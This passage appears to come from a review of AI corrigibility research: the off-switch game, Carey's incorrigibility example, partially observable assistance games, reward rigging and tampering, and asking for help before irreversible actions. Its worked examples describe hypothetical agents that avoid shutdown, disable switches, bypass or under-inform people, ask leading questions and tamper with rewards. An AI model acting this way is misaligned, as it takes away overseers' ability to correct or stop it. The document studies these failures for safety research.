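Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π and measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is what those corrections would lose if they were random. If the person judges perfectly and the action has an expected value of 4, the incentive is 1.58 when σ is 8, 0.33 when σ is 4, and 0.02 when σ is 2.

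A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful to its users when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot too certain to let people switch it off and one too uncertain to be efficient.

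### When waiting has a price

In the off-switch game, waiting carries no penalty. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results need this assumption. In the example, if the person is a perfect judge and the robot is inclined to act, waiting raises the expected reward by 10 times the probability that the action is bad. If asking her lowers the reward by 1, a robot that is more than 90% sure the action is good will act without consulting her.

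The stopping rules that spare people needless questions therefore also determine when an agent stops submitting its plans for approval. This matters less if an agent that starts without asking will still obey an order to stop. In the game, skipping the question and disabling the switch are the same move. In a real system, a designer can penalize the agent for asking questions without giving it any way to block an interruption, but that protection comes from the design of the switch rather than the value of the person's answer.

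### Certainty, earned or not

The robot in the game can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. An essay on the website Arbital calls a closely related difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned all it can about what people want, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to obey them.

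Suppose the robot can read the household's old messages and believes they correctly show whether the action is good 90% of the time. If they favour the action, the robot's probability that it is good rises from 0.7 to 0.95. Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time was worth 2 points before the robot read the messages but is worth −0.5 afterwards, so the robot overrules her. This is the right decision if the messages are as reliable as the robot thinks and her mistakes are unrelated to them. If the messages are right only 60% of the time, the robot makes the same calculation, but the true probability is 0.78 and overruling her loses 1.2 points on average.

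In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how much can go wrong when the reward model itself contains an error. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier name for assistance games. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one robot in ten has a sign error in the formula that turns θ into a reward.

| Action | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
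| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot computes it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action at either value of θ, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This loss alone makes the average outcome negative, however well she instructs the robot. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the command as evidence about θ and carries on.

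Carey then makes the robot obey the shutdown command automatically. The person can now tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it takes the risky path. The person gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the command works, it does so, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, so nobody gains anything. Carey also tries giving the robot a shutdown reward exactly equal to what it would have earned by continuing. The outcome then depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or slightly raises the robot's reward.

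Defenders of the approach can answer that the faulty robot wasn't uncertain enough. Suppose it allows a 10% chance that its formula has the wrong sign, and believes the person gives a wrong order 1% of the time. When she orders it to shut down, it puts the chance that continuing will lose 50 points at about 84%, and it stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to represent a robot's uncertainty accurately.

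Carey objects that the designer would have to include every error that might matter, and that reasoning over all of them is intractable. In 2017 Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. Their robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and checks whether its model predicts the orders it receives. If the model fails the check, the robot keeps obeying. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It hears the person order "the action" every time, predicts this perfectly, passes the check, and then does the wrong thing for as long as it runs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Milli's and Carey's papers as opposite sides of a debate over whether this approach has a "feature" or a "bug".

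The two sides agree on more than those labels suggest. Hadfield-Menell argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that a robot must sometimes depart from a person's orders to do better than she would. He also shows that a robot whose model leaves out something she cares about will keep taking suboptimal actions with some probability forever. Carey thinks a safe design may be possible within the same framework. He wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and an agent with no incentive to remove it. The off switch is for cases where the rest of the system has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the reward model being right.

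### When the agent knows things the person doesn't

Even with a correct reward model and a perfectly rational person, the incentive to wait can disappear if each side sees only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant that deletes files. The person knows which version of the operating system she runs, while the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code gives a payoff of 0.

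| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is then 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that the code is modern whenever she is asked, so she can accept it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to 1.75, but the assistant runs code without asking her half the time.

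This problem goes away if the assistant can tell her which code it has, because she can then make every decision herself, for an expected payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to bypass a rational person if it can communicate everything it sees, or if she already knows everything it knows. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that in its version of the game the person has no incentive to lie in her own message.

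Partial improvements in what the person can see or what the assistant can tell her can make things worse by leading the assistant to consult her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking. A question then shows her that the code is the other type, which helps her decide how to answer, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Giving the assistant a few more messages to choose from can also reduce how often it waits. In one family of examples, the assistant always waits, but with a single extra message it almost never does.

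Garber and colleagues argue that plans that bypass the person can be a problem even when they yield the highest payoff in the game, because that payoff may not include everything she cares about, such as staying in control. They also consider a person who ignores what the assistant's question implies, which is probably closer to how people behave. In that case, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

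The study assumes a single decision and free questions, and Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. But the conditions they require are common enough. For example, a coding agent has usually read files that its user hasn't, and it can't fit everything it read into one question.

### A robot that lets itself be steered

Another defence changes how the agent interprets people. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who build a structure out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each place one more. The wide structure needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

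A *literal* robot assumes that the person builds as if she were alone. Someone who wants the wide structure must then start at the side, while someone who wants the tall one might start in either place. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide structure, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.25 this gives 0.4, which is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall structure. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall one. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get the wide structure.

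A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person chooses her block with the robot's reaction in mind. If she wanted the tall structure, she would do better to start on top, which would leave the robot in no doubt. So when she places a block at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the wide structure, and its probability for that structure rises to 1.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning yields the best possible pair of policies for a class of assistance games in which each goal has its own signal, which the person can send without penalty. Computing these policies takes about as much computation as planning for a known goal, whereas assistance games in general are intractable.

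Critics point out that pragmatic robots can misread a person who isn't trying to signal. The average payoffs in the block example, with b = 0.25, show the trade-off.

| Robot | Person builds as if alone | Person signals her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic | 1.25 | 2.0 |

If the person wants the tall structure and happens to start at the side, the pragmatic robot is certain of the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, so people have more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. That is true of someone who knows the convention, but Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives reason to worry about everyone else. In a related game, strategies built on communication can do arbitrarily badly when the person and the robot use different codes.

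"Corrigible" here also means only that the person can steer the robot towards any goal on its list. The result doesn't cover a goal missing from the list or a fault like Carey's sign error. The researchers tested the method by computing the block example, without human participants.

### Steering the answers

An agent that learns its reward from answers may also be able to influence them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two conditions that rule out different kinds of manipulation. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In symbols, each possible environment μ has fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for the reward functions R, and the agent learns about R only by learning about μ:

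P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history), summed over environments μ

The weaker condition is that the process be *unriggable*, meaning that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 by a banker's standards, while succeeding as a doctor is worth 1 by a doctor's standards.

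| What the child knows about the parents | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each will name either career with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because the resulting reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. A child who cared about either career for its own sake would never accept that penalty for an answer it could predict.

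Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this problem, in which every step loses 0.1 and the mother's answer counts as the correct one. When an agent already knew that she would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her and earned 9.5, instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. As long as it didn't ask, its learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so it went for the money and expected 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. In the unriggable case, the agent asked the father because he stood closer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45, since the parents disagreed half the time.

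An agent is uninfluenceable if it has a correct response model and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about a fixed θ. Its belief after an answer will, on average, equal its belief before, so it can't expect to push that belief in a convenient direction. This protection fails if the response model leaves out the agent's own effect on the answer.

Suppose the robot in the off-switch example asks whether its action is good, and its model treats every answer as 90% reliable. If it words the question neutrally, answers really are 90% reliable, and asking is worth 6.0 points on average. If it asks a leading question, 95% of people say "yes" whatever they think. Based on the robot's beliefs after each answer, the leading question appears to be worth 8.6 points, but it is actually worth 3.8, less than acting without asking. A robot that plans with the faulty model has no particular reason to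 prefer the leading question. But if a designer trains the robot by trial and error and scores it by the reward it believes it earned, the robot will learn to ask the leading question.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent with a more direct method. One of its actions, tampering, permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. If ordinary rewards reach at most 1, ten steps without tampering earn at most 10, while tampering at the first step earns more than 18 over the remaining nine. Shutting down earns 0. If later rewards aren't discounted, an agent that maximises its total reward will tamper. Uncertainty about the state of the world doesn't change this, because the replacement reward is the same in every state.

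An agent told to maximise "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" has a reason to write the reward itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. The designer instead specifies the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

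Making the learning process uninfluenceable conflicts with being able to correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must decide in advance what counts as an answer and whose answers count, and people can then correct a mistake in those definitions no more easily than the agent can.

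### Asking before an irreversible action

All the agents above weigh the penalty for asking a question against the expected loss from a mistake. This is risky when a mistake can't be undone. If a designer sets the penalty for a disaster at 1,000 points and the penalty for a question at 1, the agent skips the question whenever the chance of disaster is below 0.1%. If it takes 1,000 separate actions just under that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. That is reasonable only if the designer set the right penalty for a disaster.

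An alternative is to limit the chance of disaster directly and let that determine the number of questions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers a set of plausible models of the world and plans for the worst of them. At any step it can hand control to a mentor, who may be a person. If the agent's class of models satisfies certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing any kind of event that has never happened before, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

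Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied the problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Because the payoffs are multiplied, safe rounds can't make up for a risky one, and even small risks build up. A 99.9% chance in each of 1,000 rounds gives an overall chance of only 37%. The agent may ask a mentor what to do, and it can apply the answer to similar situations.

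Similarity alone isn't enough. Suppose every situation is a point between 0 and 1, and copying the mentor's answer from a distance r away raises the chance of catastrophe by up to r. To keep the total added risk below 1% over 10,000 rounds, r can be at most one millionth. The interval has room for about a million situations that far apart, so the agent may have to ask in every round. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

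They also assume that the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn from examples by standard methods. Suppose a host wants the robot to empty every wine glass filled below a certain threshold and leave the others alone, but the robot doesn't know the threshold. It asks only about glasses that are fuller than any she has told it to empty and less full than any she has told it to leave. If the fill levels are random, it needs about 20 questions on average for 10,000 glasses, and it never empties one she wanted to keep. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove a result of this kind for any rule that is learnable in their sense. As the number of rounds grows, the share in which the agent asks approaches zero, and so does its shortfall compared with the mentor.

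These guarantees don't require an estimate of how bad a disaster would be, but they need a mentor who is available in time and whose own choices are safe. The agent must also perceive whatever makes a new situation different. If the host considers the wine's vintage as well as the level in the glass, and the robot measures only the level, it will empty an expensive glass without asking.
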